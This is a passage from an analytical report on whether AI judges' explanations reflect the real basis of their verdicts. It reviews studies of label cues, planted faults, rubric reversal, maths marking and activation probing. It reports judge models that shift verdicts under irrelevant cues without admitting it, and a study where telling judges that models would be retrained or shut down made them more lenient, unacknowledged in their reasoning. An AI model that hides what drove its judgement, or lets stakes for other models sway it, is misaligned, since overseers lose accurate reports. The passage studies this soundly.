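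| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split about evenly between the summaries and never answered "tie", although the prompt allowed it. With true labels, they shifted strongly towards summary 1, which was labelled as a language model's work. This looks like a bias in favour of language models.

But if the judges favoured the language-model label, they should have moved towards summary 2 when the labels were swapped. Three of the five gave exactly the same totals with true and swapped labels. Gemma's preference for summary 1 fell by 20 points and Llama's by 10, but both still preferred it. The wording of the labels therefore explains at most a modest part of the movement. Most of it came from having labels at all, and a meaningless badge had much the same effect on three of the judges. It is unclear why labels should push a judge towards summary 1. The judges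 still fail the test of cue invariance, because adding labels changed their verdicts.

The raw counts are more informative than Tapwal and colleagues' own measure, which doesn't show the size of the shift. The measure compares verdicts with and without labels, and divides the movement towards the summary the label favours by the total movement in both directions. It can therefore reach 1.00 on a tiny shift if nothing moves the other way. Gemma's score of 1.00 with true labels reflects 460 extra choices of summary 1. Under a stricter protocol, Qwen2.5 scores 0.77 for 10 extra choices in 1,000. The scores for swapped labels are also hard to use, because the paper is inconsistent about which summary those labels are supposed to favour.

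The paper also compared explanations for pairs where the verdict was the same with and without labels. An automatic test checked whether the wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. It was closer to the favoured label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations, 25 to 35% of Llama's, and 10% or less for the other three models. A second measure, the distance between the explanations given with and without labels, was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, unrelated texts would score about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries seem unlikely to differ more than that, so this figure is best set aside.

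### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tried two protocols meant to give the reasons more influence on the verdict. In the criterion-guided protocol, the judge assesses accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it chooses. In the evidence-first protocol, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone, which it can no longer change, and the scores determine the verdict.

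Asking the judge to work through criteria helped only when there were no labels. Without labels, the criterion-guided judges called 71 to 84% of the pairs ties. With true labels, they called only 8 to 22% ties and chose summary 1 in most of the remaining pairs. The wording of the labels again hardly mattered, since swapping them changed the share of choices for summary 1 by no more than about 2 points for any judge. Under the evidence-first protocol, 82 to 94% of the verdicts were ties regardless of the labels.

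The researchers also changed the style of one summary, either padding it with redundant text or making its tone more assertive. The ranges below cover the five judges.

| Protocol | Shift to padded summary (points) | Explanations that echo the padding | Shift to assertive summary (points) | Explanations that echo the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 | 30–55% | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Criterion-guided | 9–14 | 48–70% | 8–14 | 50–70% |
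| Evidence first | 0–2 | 15–26% | 0–2 | 18–26% |

Criterion-guided judging did worse than judging with no structure, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the ranges for the two protocols overlap and the paper reports no confidence intervals. A list of criteria may let the judge attribute the effect of style to a criterion, counting padding as completeness or an assertive tone as fluency. An explanation can also "echo" the padding without admitting its influence, for example by praising a repetitive summary for being detailed.

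In the fifth condition, the judges gave a verdict with swapped labels, saw the true labels, and judged again. They changed 75 to 85% of their verdicts under the direct and criterion-guided protocols, and 5 to 22% under the evidence-first protocol. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the labels drove the revisions.

The counts for Mistral make that hard to accept. With swapped labels and a direct verdict, it chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons. It did the same when it had true labels from the start. When true labels replaced the swapped ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts. If the figures describe the same comparisons, every change was a move away from summary 1, which it had always chosen when the labels were true from the start. The same reasoning applies to Zephyr, which changed 82% of its verdicts.

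A more likely explanation is that the judges treated the correction as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The experiment has no control to rule this out, such as asking the judge again without changing the labels. The 75 to 85% may therefore measure how often a small model changes its verdict when asked to reconsider. That would still worry anyone who relies on such a judge, but it would need a different remedy.

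The evidence-first protocol is still promising, since it did best on nearly every test and has a sensible rationale. "Tie" was usually the right answer for these pairs, so those answers count in the protocol's favor, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have passed every test. The tests therefore can't show whether a judge using the protocol would detect a real difference. The council's tool has to return "Pass" or "Needs work" on a single report, with no tie available, and a judge that resists irrelevant labels by hesitating may be no better at finding a missing method. Before adopting the protocol, the council would need to try it on reports with known faults.

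### Telling a judge what will follow from its verdict

Suppose the council's prompt mentions that a consultant will lose her fee if her report gets "Needs work". The threat to her fee is not evidence about the report, so it should not affect the verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on judges that rate a language model's responses as safe or unsafe.

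They collected 1,520 responses that were clearly safe, clearly harmful, borderline, or refusals. Three judges rated each response under a neutral instruction and three others. One of the other instructions added that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight is for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of borderline responses. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral instruction and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. The researchers searched its written reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, release and consequences, and report no match in 4,560 judgements.

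The leniency is probably real for borderline responses in that set, called HarmBench. All three added instructions lowered all three judges' unsafe rates there, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. Results were mixed on similar responses from a second set, WildGuard, where the release instruction that produced the 9.8-point drop raised the same judge's unsafe rate by 2.4 points. Across both sets and all four kinds of response, 46 of the 72 unsafe rates in the detailed results fell, 16 rose and 10 did not change. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but averaging its detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6.

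Gupta and colleagues had expected the release instruction to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then do more damage. They suggest that training has taught the models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But verdicts would also move in the same direction under opposite consequences if the consequences were irrelevant and any extra paragraph of "important context" made the judges more lenient. The experiment needed another instruction, just as long and urgent in tone, that mentioned no consequences. Tapwal and colleagues likewise found that labels with opposite meanings moved verdicts in the same direction.

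There are reasons to doubt the finding of no acknowledgements. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, which would make the count too low. A count of exactly zero is also odd because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A judge reasoning about dangerous chemicals could easily use these words without considering what will happen to the model under evaluation. Their absence from thousands of pieces of reasoning suggests that someone should check whether the search worked. The detailed tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements.

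### A suggested score

A cue can also be good information. In the study by Preiss and Yang, the suggested scores came from human experts. Reviews became more favourable when the suggestion corrected a score that had been too low, and less favourable when it corrected one that had been too high. Among reviews whose scores started too high, the share of sentences about novelty or world-leading work fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points when the score came down to the experts' level, and rose by 4.3 points when it stayed too high.

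Much of this change may be due to chance rather than to the suggested score. In the setting that Preiss and Yang analysed most closely, a small Llama model produced 294 pairs of reviews, one with the suggested score in the prompt and one without. Without the suggestion, 144 scores matched the experts' and 150 did not. With it, the model corrected 69 of the 150 wrong scores but also changed 51 of the 144 right ones, even though the prompt now contained the right score. A model that simply followed the suggestion would not have made these new errors, so its scores seem to have been unstable, and some of the 69 corrections were probably luck too.

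So the text and the score change together, but the suggested score was only one cause of the changes. The suggestion had a clearer effect on a much larger Llama model, which corrected 76 of 106 wrong scores and made only 16 new errors.

The reviews also covered the experts' praise much better than their criticism. On a scale where 1 means full coverage, reviews whose scores had started too low averaged 0.76 to 0.79 for the experts' favourable points. Reviews whose scores had started too high averaged 0.20 to 0.24 for the unfavourable points, even when the score came down to the right level. A review could therefore reach the correct lower score and still omit the experts' reasons for it.

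Preiss and Yang did not count how many reviews mentioned the suggested score, and their instructions left little room for it. They told the reviewer that the score came from another model, and to start from it and depart from it only on substantial evidence. They also required each part of the review to rest on evidence from the paper and allowed nothing outside a fixed form. A model that followed these instructions would use the score without mentioning it. If a council gives its judge outside information, such as the mark from an earlier draft, it should add a field to the form for what the judge used besides the report. The judge might not fill in the field honestly, but without it even a faithful judge would have nowhere to mention the earlier mark.

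### When silence is harmless

An explanation needn't mention a cue that had no effect. None of the six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* ever mentioned the author's gender, but swapping the gender labels shifted their verdicts by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, so their explanations were probably accurate to leave it out. Claude 3 Haiku also never mentioned dates, and that omission is damning because dates did shift its verdicts. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless we also know how much the cue shifted the verdicts.

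A cue can have a clear overall effect without changing most verdicts. GPT-4o's 30-point shift on factual answers could have occurred with 70 of the 100 pairs getting the same verdict under either labelling. In some of those pairs, one answer may have been so much clearer that the date had no influence, and an explanation that praised its clarity would be faithful. The date could also have supported a verdict without being needed for it, as with the family whose assets and home each barred it from public housing. So the 70 explanations could omit the date without all being false, but the test cannot show that all of them were faithful.

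*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The hint may work indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to a real fault. For example, if the council's prompt mentions that an earlier reader doubted the consultant's sources, the judge may check them and discover that two do not exist. "Two sources do not exist" would then be a faithful explanation, though an auditor would still want to know why the judge checked only this consultant's sources.

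Planted-cue experiments put a strong, obvious cue next to the text to see what happens. They don't measure how often something similar decides an ordinary verdict, so they don't show that explanations are generally unfaithful. When no such cue is present, the stated reasons may well be the real ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives some support for this, since it found that models' explanations help, on average, to predict the models' behaviour.

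But most real documents contain cues. The consultant's report has her name, her firm's logo and a date on the cover, and its length and tone are cues too. These may affect a judge less than a blunt sentence saying that the text dates from 1950, or more because they run through the whole document, and tests with planted labels can't settle which.

Irrelevant cues probably affect borderline verdicts most. In Gupta and colleagues' HarmBench results, the added instructions changed the unsafe rate by at most 1.3 points for refusals, but by up to 9.8 points for borderline responses. A cue is most likely to decide the outcome when the document itself doesn't clearly settle it, and these borderline verdicts are also the ones that authors are most likely to contest. A consultant who appeals against a narrow "Needs work" is therefore relying on the AI's explanation in the kind of case where it is most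 likely to omit something that affected the verdict.

Removing names and dates from the report before the judge reads it is easier for the council than waiting for honest explanations, but the council cannot remove the report's length or tone.

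## Do the verdicts follow the document and the rubric?

A judge that ignored every irrelevant cue would still be useless if it also ignored the document's argument and the rubric's criteria. The verdict "Needs work: the method is not described" implies that the consultant's report would have received a better verdict if it had described its method, and that the omission would not have counted against it under a rubric with no criterion on method. Researchers test such implications by changing the document or the rubric and running the judge again.

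*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) calls a decision-maker self-faithful if its decision changes whenever the conditions it named as pivotal change. For example, a patient refused a place in a clinical trial because her cancer is not at stage IV should become eligible if it reaches stage IV. Likewise, a patient admitted because his kidney function is within the permitted range should lose his place if a later test puts it outside. The paper proves that its procedure for applying written policies to a case has this property. There is no such proof for an AI judge that writes its verdict as free text, so we have to test whether it is self-faithful.

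### Faults planted in research papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviews react to bad reasoning. They treat a paper as sound only if its method produces its results, the results support its conclusions, and the conclusions support its finding.

They took 133 papers accepted at conferences on AI and language processing. GPT-4o-mini extracted the chain behind each paper's main finding, broke one link, and then edited the passages that mentioned it so that the paper still read smoothly. These are three of their examples, slightly shortened:

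| Changed part | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The speech model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech models | It beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | The training method raises accuracy by 5% | It does so, and an even greater gain of 7% was observed |
| Result | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

An inflated finding or conclusion goes beyond the experiments. A weakened result leaves the paper's original conclusion without enough support.

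This produced 391 faulty versions. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 harmless versions by changing American spelling to British, making active sentences passive, adding a few typos, or moving tables to the end. The two sets differed from the originals by similar amounts of text. A reviewer that follows the argument should react more to the faulty versions.

The researchers compared each review of an altered paper with the same reviewer's review of the original, counting the comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. The dozen set-ups included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and the small model Phi-4, all with ordinary prompts, as well as a system of several cooperating models and two models trained on peer reviews. No set-up's reviews changed significantly more for the faulty versions than for the harmless ones on any of the three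 measures.

Three researchers checked a sample of the edits, which were highlighted for them, and judged that about 90% damaged the paper's soundness. They agreed with each other only weakly on this question (0.20 after correcting for chance), and some edits were debatable, such as inserting the word "significant". Human reviewers also miss overclaims like "beats all existing models". No human reviewer read the altered papers without knowing about the edits, so we don't know how many would have lowered their scores.

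The automatic reviewers may still have noticed some of the planted faults. Dycke and Gurevych looked only for a change in the review as a whole, not for mentions of the fault, and the reviews changed a great deal even when the changes to the paper were harmless. Depending on the reviewer, the statements in a review of the original and a review of a harmless version overlapped by only 27 to 57%. Suppose the number of soundness comments typically goes up or down by two or three between such versions. A reviewer that caught three planted faults in ten, and added one comment each time, would raise the average by 0.3, which is hard to detect among so much variation.

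They tried to rule this out with an artificial reviewer. They paraphrased existing reviews of the originals and, for the faulty versions, added a comment about the fault and lowered the score. All three measures detected the difference. But this reviewer caught every fault, and paraphrases of a single review vary much less than real reviews do. The check therefore doesn't show that the measures would respond to an erratic reviewer that catches only some faults.

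With more than 900 altered papers, though, a large average effect would have been visible even among erratic reviews. For the most responsive reviewer, the gap in scores between faulty and harmless versions was about an eighth of the ordinary spread among harmless versions. If the council's tool behaved this way, a change in a consultant's scores after a revision would reflect the tool's inconsistency more than the quality of her argument.

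Newer AI reviewers clearly find more faults. The AAAI-26 system and OpenAIReview, which ran on newer models, identified most of the errors planted in their test papers. OpenAIReview did especially well on faults in experimental design or interpretation, which are similar to the faults Dycke and Gurevych planted. But these tests checked only whether a review identified the fault, and neither system gives a score, so the results don't show whether a newer tool's verdict would change if a paper's argument were made unsound.

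The kind of error also matters. GPT-4o-mini reportedly found around 40% of errors in an earlier study. Dycke and Gurevych argue that the model could find many of them from memory alone, for example by recalling the correct version of a standard formula. Checking whether a paper's results support its conclusions, by contrast, requires reading the paper.

A model's memory can even override the text it has been given. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and nothing in its reasoning showed that its knowledge of him was the cause. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeker. This was a writing task, but a review tool could make the same mistake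 with a report on a famous job-training scheme, judging the scheme described in its training data instead of the one in the report.

### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

The council's rubric requires a yes-or-no judgement on whether a report describes its method. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied judgements of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as naming a suitable drug and the correct starting dose. Several models wrote answers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, judged whether each answer met each criterion.

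They then trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two verdicts, was 80 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a program that always predicted the more common verdict would be right 78 to 89% of the time on the main set. The paper's figures for precision and recall are inconsistent with its figures for balanced accuracy, so the exact level is doubtful, but simpler programs also did better than chance.

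This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. A criterion that demands a particular drug and dose, for example, is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this, and ran two paired experiments that control for the difficulty of the item.

One test kept the conversation and the criterion the same but reversed the answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the judge saw each answer separately. The test produced 493 usable pairs.

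| Satisfying answer | Violating answer | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 | 37.7% |
| Pass | Pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Fail | Fail | 112 | 22.7% |
| Fail | Pass | 88 | 17.8% |

Only the top row, with 37.7% of the pairs, has the verdicts a good judge would give. Coin tosses would put about 25% of the pairs in each row, so this judge did only somewhat better than chance. Across all rows, it passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so the answer did affect the verdict, but not by much.

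The 88 backward pairs suggest that something other than the rubric's wording affected the verdicts. A judge that used only the criterion would give both answers the same verdict. Randomness is one likely cause, since the paper lists a temperature of 1 for its model queries, which lets outputs vary between runs, and reports no reruns of unchanged answers. Faulty answers are another likely cause. Mistral-7B is a weak model for writing answers that meet a clinician's criterion, and if its "satisfying" answer got the dose wrong, the judge was right to fail it. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty. The judge may therefore be better than the 37.7% figure suggests.

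In the other experiment, they reversed the criterion for 1,000 conversations and kept the conversation and the answer the same. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Another 82% of Gemma's answers and 65% of Llama's failed under both versions, and hardly any passed under both.

A judge can be right to fail an answer on both the original and the reversed criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". The verdict has to reverse only if the new criterion is the strict negation, "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". We would expect the lopsided result if many of the reversed criteria required the opposite advice, so these percentages are weaker evidence against the judge than those from the reversed answers.

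Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is not a limitation of model capacity, but their paired experiments can't support that claim because they used a single judge with 7 billion parameters. The results are good reason to distrust that judge, but they provide little information about the much larger models that a council might buy access to.

The design is still worth copying. The council officer could take 50 reports that describe their methods well, delete the descriptions, and count how many scores on the method criterion fall. She could then keep the damaged reports, remove the method criterion from the rubric, and see whether the tool still returns "Needs work" because of the method. By deleting the sections by hand, she wouldn't need a second model to write convincing bad reports, but she would still need reruns and harmless deletions of the same length for comparison.

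### Naming the error and giving the marks anyway

An AI judge can also find the right fault but give the wrong mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had experts mark them step by step. A second person re-marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks. Four AI judges also marked all 224 answers. Each judge received the problem and a reference solution with a marking scheme, and had to analyse the student's steps before giving a mark.

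| Marker | Same mark as expert | Two or more marks off |
|---|---|---|
| Second human marker | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function and then use it to find a period and prove an inequality. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini identified this exactly and called it a "Major Error", but gave the student 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini awarded marks for later steps that were sensible but used the wrong function. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

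In another case, a student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one times a fixed number. The student checked only the first few terms and later made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both errors and took off one mark for the missing general proof and three for the sum. Its final score was 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Both explanations are accurate, and they may well be faithful, since the student did lose some marks for the faults. The error is in the number of marks deducted. The experts who applied this marking scheme did not give credit for correct work after an early slip, though doing so is a reasonable way to mark. An officer who checks only whether a stated fault is real would approve both explanations. She also needs to see how many marks the student lost for each fault, so a tool should ideally print its score on every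 criterion beside the reason for it.

These are selected cases, and Mao and colleagues do not report how often a judge names the decisive error but still gives too high a mark. They did classify the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two marks off. The judge and the expert disagreed about how severely to treat a mistake in 26 of them, about gaps in the logic in 20, and about skipped or unconventional steps in 18.

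Better instructions did not solve the problem. When told to verify the solution before marking it, Gemini was off by two or more marks on 34.8% of answers, up from 28.7%. Qwen and Gemini both stayed below 40% exact agreement when shown two marked answers to the same problem. Mao and colleagues propose training judges on the experts' marks instead.

The same judges did better on answers that language models had written in the role of students. Gemini was off by two or more marks on 12.8% of those answers. This should make us more cautious about tests with planted faults, because a language model usually plants them. A tool that catches 80% of machine-made errors may catch a smaller share of consultants' errors.

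In tasks other than marking, too, a model's explanation can mention a factor that often doesn't change its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports tests in which models made decisions, such as whether to halt a deployment, before and after researchers changed one factor in the case. When researchers raised a stated probability, 92 to 97% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned the increase, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases. This may be reasonable, because a higher probability should change a decision only if it crosses the threshold at which the model would act. But a reader who saw the probability mentioned in nearly every explanation would probably overestimate its influence.

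When explanations appealed to expected value (outcomes weighted by their probability), the decisions changed in the predicted direction in 59 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. There were too few cases to rank the models. In the same tests, some other factors changed many decisions, but the explanations didn't mention them.

### Working out the rules that a judge follows

An auditor could try to infer the judge's rules from its behaviour instead of relying on its own explanations. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* with two algorithms, CLoVE for single verdicts and GloVE for the judge as a whole. They tested both on Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two small models that label text as harmful or harmless.

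Suppose a judge wrongly marks "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE first asks a separate language model for concepts that would support each possible verdict. An older method, LIME, then estimates which words in the question affected the verdict by removing words and checking how the verdict changes. It finds that "cut off" pushed the verdict towards harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it towards harmless. Finally, a language model discards every concept that these words do not support. The remaining concepts form a rule that the question is harmful *because* of cutting off heads, *despite* the culinary context. The judge's owner can use the "despite" part to see what to add to the definition of harm, in this case an exception for cooking.

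GloVE combines thousands of such rules into a short list. It groups similar concepts that support the same verdict, has a language model propose common labels, and uses a program called FactReasoner to choose the label that follows from the largest number of concepts in the group. GloVE then replaces those concepts with the label, keeps their links to the "despite" concepts, and repeats the process. Without the FactReasoner step, the rules' agreement with Granite Guardian fell from 99% to zero on one dataset but rose slightly on another.

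The *fidelity* of the rules is the share of texts on which they give the same verdict as the judge. Across seven datasets, it ranged from 71 to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57 to 97% for LlamaGuard. The highest figures are less impressive than they look because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that calls everything harmful would agree with a competent judge nearly every time. XSTest is a harder test because it includes innocent questions that sound dangerous, like the one about fish. Fidelity on XSTest was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard.

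Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that builds rules from single words. GloVE did as well or better for Granite Guardian, but for LlamaGuard, GELPE matched or beat it on six of the seven datasets. However, GELPE's accuracy can be misleading. On XSTest, it agreed with LlamaGuard 63% of the time but missed nearly all the texts that LlamaGuard called harmful, while GloVE found far more of them.

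People often mispredicted the judge's verdicts even after seeing the rules. In a user study, 18 colleagues at IBM saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the verdicts on ten XSTest questions. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set improved people's predictions.

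Gajcin and colleagues conclude that people struggled to understand the rules, and see a trade-off between making rules faithful and making them easy to read. The rules' inaccuracy may also have contributed. On XSTest, the rules matched one judge's verdicts 74% of the time and the other's 60%, so even a participant who applied them perfectly could not have expected to do much better.

CLoVE would need substantial changes before a council could use it on reports. The officer wants to tell whether a verdict reflects a missing description of the method or the report's short length. CLoVE keeps a concept only if words in the text support it, so it would probably discard "the method is not described", which is about missing words. It would also miss length, because no particular word makes a report short.

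More simply, she could check where the explanations the tool already gives are unreliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests, for each feature of a case, whether explanations mislead readers more often when that feature changes. It takes the share of badly misleading explanations among pairs of cases where the feature differs and divides it by the share among pairs where the feature is the same. Suppose explanations mislead every reader in 12% of pairs of reports that differ in length and in 4% of pairs that do not. The ratio is 3, so the officer would know that the explanations are less reliable when length differs, but not what rule the judge applies to length.

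### Do human scores follow human reasons?

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, give some idea of how closely human reviewers' scores follow from the strengths and weaknesses they list. They sampled 4,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and used GPT-4o to sort the points in each review into categories such as novelty, experiments and writing. A simple statistical model then predicted the reviewer's initial rating, in four bands, from these categories and the number of words the reviewer wrote about strengths and weaknesses.

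They measured the predictions by macro-F1. For each band, this score combines how many of the band's reviews the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that band. The results are then averaged over the bands. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give roughly 0.25. The full model scored 0.49, and the version with word counts alone scored 0.43.

So most of the model's predictive power did not require the content of the reviewers' complaints. Reviewers wrote about 168 words on weaknesses and 90 on strengths for papers that earned an oral presentation, compared with 220 and 56 for withdrawn papers.

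The word counts are of the review, not the paper, and a paper with more faults takes more words to criticise, so this does not mean that human reviewers mark by length as a bad AI judge might. The categories are also very coarse. "Insufficient baselines" may describe a missing comparison that justifies rejecting the paper or one that could be added in an afternoon, and the model treats both alike. GPT-4o will have mislabelled some points, and reviewers differ in how generously they use the scale. A careful reader of the full reviews would surely predict the ratings better than 0.49, so the low figure is not evidence that the reasons were rationalisations.

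A higher figure would not have shown that the reasons were real, since people too can settle on a score first and then find weaknesses to match it. Kargaran and colleagues rightly warn that their results are correlations. Complaints about novelty correlate more strongly with low ratings than complaints about motivation do, but this doesn't show that the same person would have given a more novel paper a better rating.

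The period after the first reviews comes a little closer to an experiment, because authors can reply with new evidence and reviewers can then change their scores. In 2024, 81% of scores stayed the same, as did 75% in 2025. Among the scores that changed, the best predictors were the reviewer's own first score and the average score of the other reviewers. Reviewers who had scored a paper low when the others scored it high tended to raise their scores. Clarifications backed by evidence were also associated with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones, but these estimates were much less certain.

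Human reviewers therefore also seem to be influenced by something outside the document. Following colleagues is more defensible than following a date label, since another expert's score is evidence about the paper. The reviewer may also have been persuaded by a colleague's argument rather than the score. Kargaran and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews. To compare people with AI judges directly, researchers would have to give human reviewers the faulty and harmless papers from Dycke and Gurevych, unlabelled, and see which scores fell.

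## Can the basis of a verdict be read inside the model?

Anyone who has a language model's files can record every number the model computes on the way to a verdict, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean. Nobody can make a similar record of a human reviewer's thinking to find out whether it was a colleague's argument or score that changed her mind.

A model represents each token of a report as a list of numbers, often thousands long. These lists are the model's internal activity. They pass through a few dozen layers, and each layer updates them using the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probability of every possible next token, including the ones that begin "Pass" and "Needs work".

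### Probes, steering and belief tracking

A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates a property of a text from the model's internal activity. To build one that detects a missing method section, a tester would run 200 reports through the judge, half of them with a method section, and record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers for each report. She would then choose a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum separates the reports with a method section from those without one, and test the formula on new reports.

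If the probe works, the judge's activity contains information about whether a report describes its method, but the verdict may not depend on it. A model picks up far more about a text than it needs for any one task. For example, a probe could probably also detect whether the report uses British or American spelling, which may have no effect on the verdict.

To find out whether the judge uses the information, the tester has to change it. *Steering* means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activity and watching the output. To get a direction for "describes its method", she could average the activity over reports with a method section and subtract the average over the same reports without one. The steered activity is then

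*h′* = *h* + α*sd*

where *h* is the original activity, *d* is the direction scaled to length 1, *s* is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and α sets the strength of the push. If "Needs work" becomes less likely as α grows, the direction affects the verdict. She also has to try other directions for comparison, because a strong push of any kind may disturb the output.

*Belief tracking* tests whether the judge's likely verdict changes as it writes its reasons. After each sentence, the tester interrupts the judge, adds the words that would introduce the verdict, and records the probability of each possible verdict, which is all that "belief" means here.

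### Probing and steering 25 essay scorers

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used probes and steering on 25 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The texts were 75 human-scored answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Its writing tasks are short answers (about 47 words), emails (117) and essays (214). Raters apply up to six criteria, such as grammar, vocabulary and relevance of the argument.

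The researchers recorded each model's activity at the point where it would write its score and fitted a probe at every layer to predict the human score. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. At the best layer, *R*² averaged 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. After a correction for picking the best of many layers, the probe beat chance in 9 of the 25 models on short answers, 22 on emails and all 25 on essays.

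The information was usually clearest partway through the model. By the last layer, *R*² had typically fallen by a third, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task it was below zero. The models' own scores also correlated only modestly with the human scores (median 0.41). Many of these models therefore seem to have had information about an essay's quality that their scores did not reflect. The probes may also have picked up something that merely goes along with quality, such as length. Huang and colleagues shuffled the human scores to rule out luck, but shuffling can't rule out an effect of length or similar features.

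To find a direction for each criterion, they had a larger model damage 26 good answers on one criterion at a time, for example by misspelling words but leaving the grammar alone. Two trained raters checked all 104 damaged versions and identified the intended fault in each. The criteria had partly separate directions in the emails and essays, but the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable in the short answers.

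They then steered the models as they scored the damaged answers, and measured the change in the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For five of the six criteria, pushing along the criterion's direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on a scale that ran to 5 or 6. The direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect on the score, even though it was among the most distinct.

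Huang and colleagues expected that if the models controlled the criteria separately, the grammar direction would help an essay with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction would. On average, the matching direction did better by only 0.0074 points, less than 2% of its effect. The advantage was 8% for the quarter of directions that they had measured most reliably. They conclude that the directions are different ways of adjusting one shared control. Human raters may be similar, since their overall impression often influences the marks they give for separate criteria (the halo effect).

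The experiment doesn't quite establish a shared control, because the models gave only one overall score. Suppose a judge marks grammar and vocabulary separately and adds up the marks. Raising its grammar mark by a point raises the total by a point whichever fault the essay has, unless the grammar mark is already at its maximum. The researchers also removed the part that all the directions share, and what remained no longer raised the score. But in a judge that adds up marks, removing the average direction would leave a push that raises one mark and lowers the others, and these changes could cancel out in the total. A better test would steer a model that scores each criterion separately and check whether the grammar direction moves only the grammar score.

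In either case, an auditor could not use these directions to confirm a stated reason. If pushing on spelling raises the mark of an essay with a poor vocabulary, the higher mark doesn't show that spelling had lowered it. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect of the six criteria, stronger than the direction that best predicted the human scores. This suggests that the models relied more on the surface of the writing than on its overall quality. The 25 models had at most about 10 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so a commercial review tool may work differently.

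### A verdict that settles early

Suppose two judges give the consultant's report "Needs work" after writing the same three sentences. A tester tracks the probability of that verdict.

| Point of interruption | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reason | 50% | 95% |
| After "The structure is clear" | 40% | 94% |
| After "The sources are adequate" | 35% | 94% |
| After "The method is not described" | 90% | 96% |

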